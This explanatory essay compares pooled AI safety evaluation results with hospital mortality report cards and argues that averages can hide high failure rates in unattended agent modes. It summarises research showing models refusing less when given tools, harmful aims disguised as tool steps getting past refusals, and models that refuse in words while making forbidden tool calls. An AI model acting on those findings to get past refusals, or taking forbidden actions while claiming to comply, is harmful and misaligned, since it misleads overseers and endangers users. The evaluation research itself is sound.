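# How pooled evaluation results can hide dangerous ways of deploying AI systems

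## Pooled figures, deployment modes and hospital report cards

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does something it should not, such as giving instructions for a weapon or deleting files without being asked. Developers run many such tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. They often report a single percentage for the whole set of tests. But people run the same model in very different ways, from a chat window to an automated worker with access to a company's servers, and the average failure rate can be low even though the model fails often in one of them. Hospitals ran into the same problem when governments began to publish their death rates. Doctors, statisticians and officials have argued over those figures for forty years, and many of the errors they found can also occur in AI safety results.

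### What a safety evaluation counts

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out the usual vocabulary. A task is a single test with a defined input and a criterion for success. Because a model's output varies, testers give it the same task several times, and each attempt is a trial. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, scores the trial. Graders often check the outcome, meaning the state of the world when the trial ends, because a model's own account of its work can be wrong. For example, a flight-booking system may report a reservation that does not exist in the database.

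Many evaluations now test agents, which are language models that act in steps through tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that passes the model its inputs and runs its tool calls. An agent evaluation therefore tests the model and scaffold together, and its results may not hold with a different scaffold.

Each trial is one case. A case is a failure if the grader finds the unwanted behaviour, and the failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of cases. The pooled rate is the failure rate across all cases, regardless of how the system was running.

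A group of cases counted separately is a stratum (plural strata). Suppose that stratum k contains nₖ of the N cases in an evaluation, and that fₖ of them are failures. Its failure rate is pₖ = fₖ/nₖ and its share of the tests is wₖ = nₖ/N. Adding up the failures in all strata and dividing by N gives the pooled rate r:

r = Σ wₖpₖ

The pooled rate is thus a weighted average of the separate failure rates. The weights wₖ, which add up to 1, are the test mix, the share of tests that used each way of running the system. The shares in real use, uₖ, are the use mix, which need not resemble the test mix. If the failure rates measured in the tests also hold in practice, the overall failure rate for users is Σ uₖpₖ.

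Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) show how much a pooled attack success rate depends on the weight given to each deployment mode. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test coding agents against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while working. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded in a mode with automatic review of the model's actions, and 19.03% succeeded in a mode called Full Access. With equal numbers of tests in the two modes, the pooled rate is 12.4%. With the same two failure rates, the rate in use would be about 7.2% if nine in ten sessions used automatic review, and 17.7% if only one in ten did.

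### Deployment modes

A deployment mode is a way of running a system, defined by the tools the model can use, what it has permission to change, whether a person approves its actions, how long it runs, how many agents work at once, and which safeguards are on.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has separate settings for which actions need approval and what the agent can access, and the two are easy to confuse. According to Anthropic, the agent in Manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. The bypassPermissions mode skips nearly all of these checks. Users separately configure a sandbox, which limits what a command can access once it runs. An agent that acts without approval in a tight sandbox may be safer than one that asks before every command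 on a machine that stores many passwords.

The number of agents also varies. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a range from one agent in one thread, to several agents working in separate copies of a project, to an orchestrator that works through a backlog of tasks and needs a person only when something fails.

The following table compares three typical ways of running one and the same model.

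| | Chat window | Coding assistant that asks first | Overnight unattended run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | None, or a web search | File editor, shell, network | File editor, shell, network, often a browser or internal systems |
| Permission to act | Can change nothing outside the conversation | Can change files and run commands on the user's machine | Can change whatever its credentials and sandbox allow |
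| Human approval | A person reads each reply and decides what to do with it | A person approves most edits and commands beforehand | Nobody approves actions; a person reviews the finished work |
| Length of run | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours, with frequent stops | Many hours |
| Number of agents | One | Usually one | One or many |
| Safeguards | Training and filters on the conversation | Training, filters and the approval prompt | Training, filters and perhaps a classifier or sandbox |

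Suppose the model wrongly concludes that a directory of files is disposable. In the chat window, it can only advise someone to delete the directory. The coding assistant has to show the command to a person, who may refuse. In the overnight run, the agent deletes the files unless a classifier or a sandbox stops it. Unsupervised operation means running an agent like this, without a person approving its actions before they take effect. According to Anthropic, engineers at the company Nuro already leave research agents running overnight in auto mode and receive finished code changes to review in the morning.

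Requiring approval can also provide less oversight in practice than it appears to. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode. A developer that tested only the mode that asks for permission would miss a quarter of those sessions.

The mix of uses changes, sometimes quickly. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the default settings still required approval for every file write and shell command. On 14 August the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and it later did the same for the rest. Growth in the number of users also affects the mix. Anthropic reported that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and suggested that the larger group's more varied sessions were one reason the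 longest runs had become somewhat shorter. By Anthropic's count, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. A system card's results still reflect the mix of tests at its release date.

### The origin of hospital report cards

A hospital report card is a published comparison of hospitals or surgeons by their patients' outcomes, usually deaths. The idea goes back to Florence Nightingale, the nurse and reformer, and William Farr, a physician who compiled statistics for the British government. Both believed that bad hygiene in hospitals was killing patients, and they wanted to use figures to force reform. Hospitals had their own reason to collect figures, because they depended on charity and donors wanted to see results.

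In June 1861 delegates from eight London hospitals agreed to publish statistics every year. According to *To Publish or Not* (Mason and Street, 2004), a statistical journal printed figures for 1861 to 1865, beginning with fourteen London hospitals, but fewer and fewer hospitals sent returns after the second year, and publication stopped in 1866.

The best-known figure of the period was badly misleading. A table by Farr in Nightingale's *Notes on Hospitals* (1863) put "mortality" at 24 London hospitals at 90.84%. Iezzoni (1996) explains in *100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings* that Farr divided all the deaths in 1861 by the number of patients in the hospitals on one day, 8 April. London patients stayed about 30 days on average, so each bed served about twelve patients a year, but the denominator included only one of them. Dividing by the number of patients treated gave a death rate of 9.7%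 at 14 London hospitals.

Farr's critics had a second objection, which a better denominator could not answer. Many provincial hospitals refused patients who had tuberculosis or fevers or were already dying, while the city hospitals took everyone. An anonymous writer in 1864 thought it absurd to compare London's sick mechanics with "the apple-cheeked farm-laborers who seek relief at Stoke Pogis". The make-up of a hospital's patients by risk is now called its case mix. The formula for the pooled rate also applies here, with wₖ as the share of patients in risk class k and pₖ as the death rate in that class. Two hospitals can treat every class of patient equally well and still report very different death rates if one admits more dying patients. For an AI system, case mix means the make-up of its workload by deployment mode and difficulty.

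Comparative hospital death rates became public in the United States only in the 1980s. The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran the Medicare insurance programme for older Americans, had drawn up lists of hospitals with unusual death rates to guide its own quality reviewers, and had not at first planned to publish them. In 1986 the press obtained the lists under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency attached disclaimers, which newspapers apparently ignored. It had tried to predict each hospital's death rate from the characteristics of its patients, but at least one prediction was far off. *Performance Measurement for Health System Improvement*, by Smith, Mossialos and colleagues, reports that the most extreme result came from a hospice for the terminally ill, where 87.6% of Medicare patients had died against a prediction of 22.5%.

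The agency revised its methods. Its December 1987 release covered almost all acute-care hospitals. The agency let them comment before publication, and about 45% did (Los Angeles Times, 1987). By 1991, the annual report included nearly 6,000 hospitals, and the agency's head recommended it especially to hospital administrators and medical staffs (Health Care Financing Administration, *Medicare Hospital Mortality Rates*, 1991). Criticism of the data continued, and the agency stopped publishing the reports in 1993.

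New York State chose a narrower subject, cardiac surgery, and collected better data. Its Cardiac Surgery Reporting System began in 1989, after administrative records revealed large differences in surgical performance, according to Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*. The University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative* says the system was meant to assess hospitals and surgeons independently of how ill each patient was before the operation. Report cards on coronary bypass surgery appeared in 1990. In 1991 *Newsday* sued the state to obtain individual surgeons' death rates. The case ended in a compromise, and a state law then specified which figures on hospitals and surgeons the public would see, according to McLean in *The Impact of Provider-specific Report Cards on Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Volume*.

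Supporters of report cards expected patients to choose better hospitals, poor performers to improve for fear of embarrassment, and openness to restore public trust. Mason and Street add cost control to these expected benefits, since employers and insurers wanted to know what quality they were paying for. Publication also had unwanted effects, such as making some surgeons reluctant to operate on the sickest patients.

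### Limits of the hospital comparison

Hospitals and AI systems are most alike in that different hospitals get different mixes of patients, and different deployment modes get different mixes of tasks. Smith and colleagues list severity of illness, money and geography among the factors that decide which hospital a patient goes to. Users of AI systems don't choose modes at random either. Someone who leaves an agent running all night has probably given it a longer and harder task than someone who types a question into a chat window, so task difficulty tends to vary with mode.

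Bad outcomes are rare in both fields, which makes small groups hard to judge. The average death rate within 30 days of bypass surgery was 1.68% across 614 heart surgeons in five American states, according to *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*. A surgeon with that underlying rate has about an 18% chance of having no deaths in 100 operations. A deployment mode tested only 100 times can likewise have a perfect record by luck.

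Reputation is also at stake in both cases. The prompt injection results above come from an article in which Anthropic announced a feature of its own product and compared it with a competitor's. An outside firm ran the tests and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, which makes the results more credible, but Anthropic commissioned the work and decided how to present it. Anthropic also notes in the article that OpenAI had since released a new version of its automatic review that could change the results.

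The comparison with hospitals is weaker here because AI failures are harder to identify than deaths. Victorian hospitals did count deaths differently, with some including people who arrived dead and others leaving out anyone who died within 24 hours. But whether an AI system's result counts as a failure depends on the grader, and graders make mistakes. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in an airline's booking policy, although its solution was better for the customer.

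Comparisons also depend on how long each case lasts. Farr defended his strange denominator by pointing out that deaths per patient ignore length of stay, and that a hospital that keeps people for 39 days records more of their deaths than one that sends them home after 27. This was a fair point, and it applies even more strongly to agents, because a chat reply and a ten-hour run with hundreds of commands may each count as one case. Failure rates per run and per action can then rank the same two modes in opposite orders.

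Developers also have more control over the mix than hospitals do, because they write their own tests, while a hospital can at most turn some patients away. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting mix has little to do with ordinary use and will probably exaggerate the overall failure rate. A suite that consists mostly of easy chat questions will understate it. A reader who sees only the pooled rate cannot tell which kind of suite produced it.

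A developer can run the same task in every deployment mode, whereas hospital statisticians have to estimate from other patients how a patient would have done at another hospital. Trajectory Labs used the same 72 scenarios with automatic review and with Full Access, so harder attacks in one mode cannot explain the gap between 5.83% and 19.03%. Ten runs of one scenario share the same attack, though, so 720 attempts on 72 scenarios are weaker evidence about new attacks than 720 different scenarios would be.

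## How an average dilutes a failure confined to one mode

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 safety tests on a model and publishes a single failure rate. The numbers in this example are invented. Most of the tests are chat conversations. Some are supervised tool use, in which a person approves the model's actions, and a few are unattended runs.

| Mode | Tests | Share of tests | Failure rate | Failures |
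|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 9,500 | 95% | 0.2% | 19 |
| Supervised tool use | 450 | 4.5% | 2% | 9 |
| Unattended runs | 50 | 0.5% | 20% | 10 |
| All modes | 10,000 | 100% | 0.38% | 38 |

The pooled failure rate is 38 in 10,000, or 0.38%. Unattended runs fail 20% of the time, about fifty times the pooled rate and a hundred times the rate for chat. But only one test in 200 is an unattended run, so these failures add just 0.1 percentage points to the average.

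The pooled rate also barely moves when unattended runs get worse. If their failure rate doubled to 40%, the developer would count 48 failures and publish a pooled rate of 0.48%. If the failure rate in chat halved at the same time, the pooled rate would return to about 0.38%. Someone comparing the two versions would see no change, even though unattended runs fail twice as often in the new one.

If the use mix is 60% chat, 30% supervised tool use and 10% unattended runs, the overall failure rate in use is

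0.6 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.72%

This is seven times the published figure, even though the model and its failure rate in each mode are the same. Unattended runs account for about a quarter of the failures in the tests but almost three quarters of the failures in actual use.

### The highest failure rate a pooled figure allows

A reader who has only the pooled rate can still work out how bad a single mode could be. Failure rates cannot be negative, so no term wₖpₖ in the formula for the pooled rate can be larger than the total, r. It follows that

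pₖ ≤ r/wₖ

If the pooled failure rate is r, a mode that makes up a share w of the tests can fail at a rate of up to r/w. It reaches this limit only if every failure occurred in that mode. For the unattended runs, the limit is 0.38% / 0.5% = 76%, which would mean that all 38 failures were among those 50 runs. If the developer had made only 38 unattended runs, all of them could have failed without raising the pooled rate above 0.38%.

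The limit would be lower if the developer also disclosed the 0.2% failure rate in chat, because a reader could then subtract the 19 chat failures. That would leave at most 19 failures in the 50 unattended runs, a rate of 38%. These limits apply only to what happened in the tests. With so few unattended runs, the underlying rate could be even higher by chance.

By the same rule, a pooled failure rate of 0.38% guarantees that a mode fails no more than 5% of the time only if that mode makes up at least 7.6% of the tests. The overall failure rate in use is at most the pooled rate r times the largest ratio of a mode's share of use to its share of the tests, uₖ/wₖ. Unattended runs are 10% of use and 0.5% of tests, a ratio of 20, so the overall rate in use could be as high as 7.6%.

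The bound is a simple case of a result that Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use to test whether a model works for everyone. They look for the highest average loss in any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the data:

W(α) = min over η of { E[(μ − η)₊]/α + η }

Here μ is the expected loss for a case with given characteristics, E is the average over all cases, and (x)₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. If a failure counts as a loss of 1, setting η to 0 gives r/α. The minimum over η can be no larger, so the worst subgroup fails at a rate of at most r/α. The full formula gives a tighter limit but requires data on individual cases, while r/w can be calculated from two numbers that a developer could publish. In an example on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues set α at 5%, the share of the smallest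 racial group among patients aged 50 or over. At that share, the average alone cannot rule out a subgroup loss twenty times as high.

The most consequential uses can make up a much smaller share of the pooled results. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by a model, from software that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is an estimate because Anthropic had its own model classify the calls. If, hypothetically, 0.1% of all calls failed and every failure was in an irreversible call, 12.5% of the irreversible calls would have failed. The company warns that its reassuring averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier" of risk and autonomy.

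### Failures per prompt, per task and per action

A failure rate also depends on what counts as one case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where to find some code. The agent gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else, and waited for a reply until the run ended after 22 minutes. It took 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. If both count as failures, the failure rate is about 2% per action and 100% per external change. At the task level, the agent failed once in one attempt.

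Measuring harm per action can make a worse agent look safer. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated mistakes can stretch a task from 20 actions to 80. A single harmful action would then count as a rate of 1.25% instead of 5%.

Conversely, a tiny rate per action can mean a high rate per run. If each action fails with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is

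1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each action has a 0.1% chance of failure and failures are independent, a run of 200 actions has about an 18% chance of failing at least once. A chat reply that counts as a single action would fail 0.1% of the time. The long run is therefore about 180 times as likely to fail as the chat reply, even though the two modes have the same failure rate per action.

Actions in one run are rarely independent, however. At an average failure rate of 0.1% per action, a run of 200 actions has 0.2 failures on average however they cluster, but clustering changes how many runs are affected. If one run in a thousand fails at every action and the rest never fail, only 0.1% of runs contain a failure. If no run has more than one failure, 20% of runs contain one, which is the maximum and close to the 18% from the formula. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the general rule that if successes at different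 steps tend to occur together, a whole run can succeed more often than the product of the separate success rates implies.

There is evidence that errors cluster. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models made a mistake in 8.9% of reasoning steps that followed a mistake and in 3.1% of those that followed a correct step. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models software workflows of up to 20 linked subtasks. If subtasks had failed independently, the models would have completed 41.4% of the longest workflows, but they completed 74.4%. Part of the gap arises because the grading did not recheck every intermediate step. The benchmark also measures only whether agents finish their work, not whether they do so safely.

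Safety failures can also cluster by prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three responses to each prompt. One model failed in about 31.9% of responses, but roughly two thirds of the prompts produced no failures. If every prompt had been equally likely to cause a failure, only about 32% would have produced none.

Multiplying can also underestimate a run's total risk, because the risk per action may grow during the run. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents and found that failure compounds non-linearly as tasks get longer. In some of the studies, agents lost track of the original goal or repeated tool calls that had already failed. If the risk rose steadily from 0.1% to 0.3% over 200 otherwise independent actions, about 33% of runs would contain a failure. A developer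 that measured only the first few actions would predict 18%.

An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's defence against prompt injections hidden in outside material succeeded on 99.79% of queries. In an external benchmark described in the same card, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The number of attempts explains only part of the difference, because 15 independent attempts at the first test's failure rate of 0.21% would have about a 3% chance of at least one success. The two tests also used different attacks.

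### Choosing the weights

Once the unit is settled, someone still has to decide how much weight each mode gets. The table below applies four sets of weights to the failure rates in the invented example. The harm weights assume that, compared with chat, a failure does five times as much harm in supervised tool use and twenty times as much in an unattended run.

| Weighting | Chat | Supervised tool use | Unattended runs | Overall rate |
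|---|---|---|---|---|
| By tests | 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| By use | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.72% |
| Equal for each mode | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 7.4% |
| By use and harm | 14.6% | 36.6% | 48.8% | 10.5% |

An average weighted by use estimates how many failures to expect in practice, while one weighted by number of tests only describes the test suite. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains figures of both kinds. Its scores on deliberately difficult prompts are, in OpenAI's words, "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI also took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. This estimate reflects real use, but only in ChatGPT text conversations.

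A rate weighted by use still counts a rude reply and a deleted database as one failure each. To include severity, let hₖ be the average harm from a failure in mode k. The expected harm per use is then

H = Σ uₖpₖhₖ

Dividing H by Σ uₖhₖ, the harm that would result if every use failed, gives the 10.5% in the table. Estimating hₖ is difficult. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

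Yu and colleagues suggest, at a minimum, multiplying each failure rate by how common that kind of request is. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones, a roughly twofold difference. Hateful requests are also more common in real conversations, so the estimated frequency of failures differs about sixfold, with 1.1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 6.9 for hateful or toxic requests.

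Equal weights keep a large group of tests from swamping a small one. *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on detecting unsafe behaviour by agents, gives each of six benchmarks one sixth of the overall score, although they range from 289 to 2,653 examples. If the examples were pooled, the largest benchmark would count about nine times as much as the smallest. But an equally weighted average depends on how the modes are divided. If the developer in the example split chat into short and long conversations, both with a 0.2% failure rate, the average would fall from 7.4% to 5.6%.

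The choice of requests within a mode also weights the average. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark favours a permissive model if most of its requests are harmless, and a cautious model if most are dangerous.

### The argument against deciding from a pooled rate

The argument has three premises:

1. Failure rates differ between deployment modes.
2. The test mix differs from the use mix, or from where the harm falls.
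3. People decide whether to use a system on the basis of the pooled rate.

If all three are true, people will sometimes approve uses that they would refuse if they saw the separate rates. A company that accepts failure rates of up to 1% would approve all three modes based on the 0.38% in the example, although two of them exceed its limit. Conversely, a company that wants only a chatbot might reject the model because of the 2.72% failure rate in use, even though chat fails just 0.2% of the time. If the limit were 25%, seeing the separate rates would not change either company's decision.

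Some evidence suggests that modes may differ too little for pooling to hide much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds lowered the pooled safety score by only 0.8 percentage points each. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

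However, these benchmarks tested answers to questions on subjects such as social bias and truthfulness, not actions taken with real permissions, so they cannot settle whether models are less safe with tools than in conversation. Gringras's averages also combined opposite effects. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

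Tests that are harder than ordinary use, such as OpenAI's difficult prompts, can exaggerate failures in chat and still include too few unattended runs. A developer therefore can't dismiss the second premise just by arguing that, because its tests are harder, any mismatch makes the model look worse than it is. Difficult prompts also don't necessarily show whether a new model will do better or worse in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared OpenAI's difficult prompts with replayed ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13.

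Replaying real traffic only partly fixes the mismatch, and one kind of misbehaviour turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. The main experiments also left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and software that other companies had built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI has since replayed more than 54,000 of its own employees' Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, but cautions that outside use may differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world.

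The third premise is the weakest, since developers publish much more than one number. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra puts the overall rate of misaligned outcomes in simulated office work at 3.4%, and lists 6.8% for unauthorised transactions and 0.0% for destructive actions. It also compares modes, showing that the overall rate falls to 3.0% when the model has instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation. A careful buyer could use these details. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that benchmark scores can become "de facto deployment justifications", but a warning is weak evidence of how buyers, regulators and developers decide.

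### The case for pooling

Pooled rates are more stable than rates for small groups. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.27% to 0.52% for the pooled rate, but 10% to 34% for unattended runs, which had 10 failures in 50. Wan and colleagues had the same difficulty with real data. Their longest workflows came from only eleven simulated environments, and the confidence intervals of all 19 models overlapped, so they defend conclusions about the pooled level but not about how the models rank.

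Figures reported separately for each group can also mislead. In the longest workflows that centred on logging in and renewing credentials, the models that Wan and colleagues tested appeared to succeed only 6% of the time. That group contained three environments, and most of the apparent weakness came from two in which no model ever succeeded, possibly because the instructions omitted something that the grader checked.

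A pooled rate is also useful for comparisons, provided the mix of test cases stays the same. A developer that runs the same suite on every version can see whether failures are becoming rarer overall. If the mixes differ, one model can have a lower pooled failure rate than another but a higher rate in every mode, which is known as Simpson's paradox.

An average over all modes is the right figure for estimating total harm, as long as its weights match actual use. An insurer or an incident response team has to prepare for all failures, whichever mode they come from. With the use mix in the example, one million uses would produce 27,200 failures, but someone who relied on the published 0.38% would prepare for 3,800. The weights also need updating as habits change. If unattended runs grew from 10% to 20% of use and chat shrank by the same amount, the same model would produce 47,000 failures per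 million uses.

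## Whether models are less safe with tools than in conversation

Pooling results can hide a problem only if models fail more often in some deployment modes than in others. Researchers have mostly tested this by comparing conversation, in which a model can only write text, with tool use, in which it can also act. They usually send the model harmful requests and measure its refusal rate, the share it declines. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models usually refused less often when they had tools. The difference ranged from about 4 to 84 percentage points, and some of it came from how the researchers counted.

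### A joint test by government institutes

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission tested two unnamed models as agents. Model A was larger and its developer keeps its weights private, while Model B was smaller and anyone can download it. Each model received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all concerning fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks asked outright for something harmful. Others were ordinary requests with a trap, such as a prompt injection in a file or a password among tweets that the agent had to post. Human annotators marked each run as a pass or a fail.

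Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B passed 23%. The best combinations of model and risk reached 60% to 70%, whereas the best pass rates in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks were about 99%. Even prompt injection, the weakest category in the earlier exercise, had a higher pass rate than the best agent result.

The two exercises are not directly comparable, as Seah and colleagues warn, because they used different models, topics and amounts of data. The organisers also took some tasks from chatbot benchmarks and reworded them for agents, turning questions that began "how can I do this" into orders to do it. A model might well answer the question and refuse the order, or the reverse, whether or not it has tools.

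The scoring rules lowered the agents' pass rates further. On harmless tasks, an agent could fail because it refused to do the work or could not operate the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such a failure to execute. The pass rate is also a share of all tasks, including those in which a technical fault kept annotators from judging whether the agent was safe. Model B's pass rate of 23% therefore does not mean that it did something harmful in 77% of its runs.

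Chance also affects the results, though less than these rules do. Each model attempted each task once, so a pass rate of 46% in a single language has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The choice of grader matters more than chance. The organisers also had two language models judge the runs, and these disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The automated judges were usually more lenient, so the agents would probably have looked safer without human annotators.

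### The same request with and without tools

A better test gives a model the same request in conversation and with tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The requests came from AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. Each request stayed the same while the instructions around it and the available tools varied. The table shows how often the models refused in four of the five conditions.

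| Model | Conversation | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
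| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Mean | 92.2% | 94.3% | 68.9% | 53.0% |

All eight models refused less often when told to use tools, and the mean refusal rate fell by 39 percentage points. Without tools, instructions written for an agent made little difference. More than half of the mean drop appeared when the models could see the tools but were told to answer in prose. That instruction conflicted with the agent instructions, which still told the models to use tools. With the conflicting line removed, visible tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, depending on the model.

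Results in conversation were also a poor guide to which model was safer with tools. Qwen3-32B refused slightly more often than Gemma-4-31B in conversation, but less than half as often when told to use the tools.

Rodríguez and colleagues found a pattern in the models' internal activations that distinguished harmful from harmless requests in conversation. The same pattern also separated them when tools were present, with a score of 0.76 to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the pattern was equally strong, however, the models refused less often with tools, so a failure to recognise harm does not fully explain the difference. Refusals were also easier to break with tools. The researchers took requests that a model had refused in both modes and ran an automated search for small changes to the prompt that would break the refusal. Within 40 steps, the search broke every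 refusal by Llama-3.1-70B with tools and none in conversation.

The experiment's main weakness is that it used two kinds of scoring. Another language model judged the answers in conversation, while a program checked the tool conditions for calls to the harmful function. Refusals begin to fall at the same step where the scoring changes, so the data cannot fully separate a real drop from an effect of the scoring. The scoring could also have made the drop look smaller, because the program would presumably have missed cases where a model with visible tools gave harmful advice in prose and called nothing. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length before acting.

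*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a much smaller effect in five proprietary models that accept images as well as text. Tools raised the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse by 3.8 percentage points with a minimal prompt and 4.2 points with a structured one. The structure of the prompt changed that share by at most 0.5 points, so it cannot explain the effect. The content that the tools returned also made little difference, as the failure rates in the two conditions compared were 34.0% and 34.2%.

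Wording that pressures the model is another possible confounder. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) addresses it with 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three, with one adversarially worded version of the request in each group. A program checks for 20 forbidden actions, and the main measure distinguishes between a model's general tendency to refuse and its failures to carry a refusal in text over to tool calls. On this measure, too, models that refused in text did not reliably refuse in their tool calls.

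### Differences between kinds of harm

Models can refuse harmful requests less often when the requests are phrased as tool operations, though the drop depends on what the user wants. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared 1,040 pairs of requests in 13 categories of harm. One request in each pair stated a harmful aim directly, and the other expressed the same aim as a series of tool operations that each looked legitimate. The refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 45.0% for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat, and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

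Fraud and discrimination were among the categories where the models complied most often, more than half the time. The models still refused requests for hate speech at high rates. This is likely because a fraud consists of steps that are harmless in themselves, such as looking up a customer or sending a payment, whereas hate speech is harmful as text, whether or not a tool publishes it.

This design changes the wording along with the mode. A language model judged that nearly all the pairs had the same meaning, but a request written as innocuous steps can be harder to recognise as harmful even in conversation. The drop of 11 to 40 points therefore measures the combined effect of the disguised wording and the tools. This combined effect still matters for deployment, because people who misuse an agent can choose their wording.

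### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model with tools can also refuse a request in its reply while carrying it out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) built a benchmark to count such cases. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including medicine, law and finance, and asked them for data or actions that the field's rules forbid. In one run, a model queried clinical records and exported a document with forbidden settings while writing that it had to follow data protection protocols.

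The benchmark classifies each run x by two tests. The run is TC-safe (safe in its tool calls) if the model attempted no forbidden call. It is T-safe (safe in its text) if the final message contains a refusal and reveals none of the personal data planted in the simulation. A run counts as a GAP if it passes the text test and fails the tool-call test:

GAP(x) = T-safe(x) ∧ ¬TC-safe(x)

A further category, LEAK, covers runs in which the model made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data in its text.

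The 17,420 usable runs covered three versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21% to 33%. Adding a warning to check authorisation and protect personal data improved the results of all six models. Even with this warning, models refused in text but also made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with that prompt. The choice of prompt affected GPT-5.2 the most. It avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the safety warning, but only 16% with a prompt that encouraged tool use.

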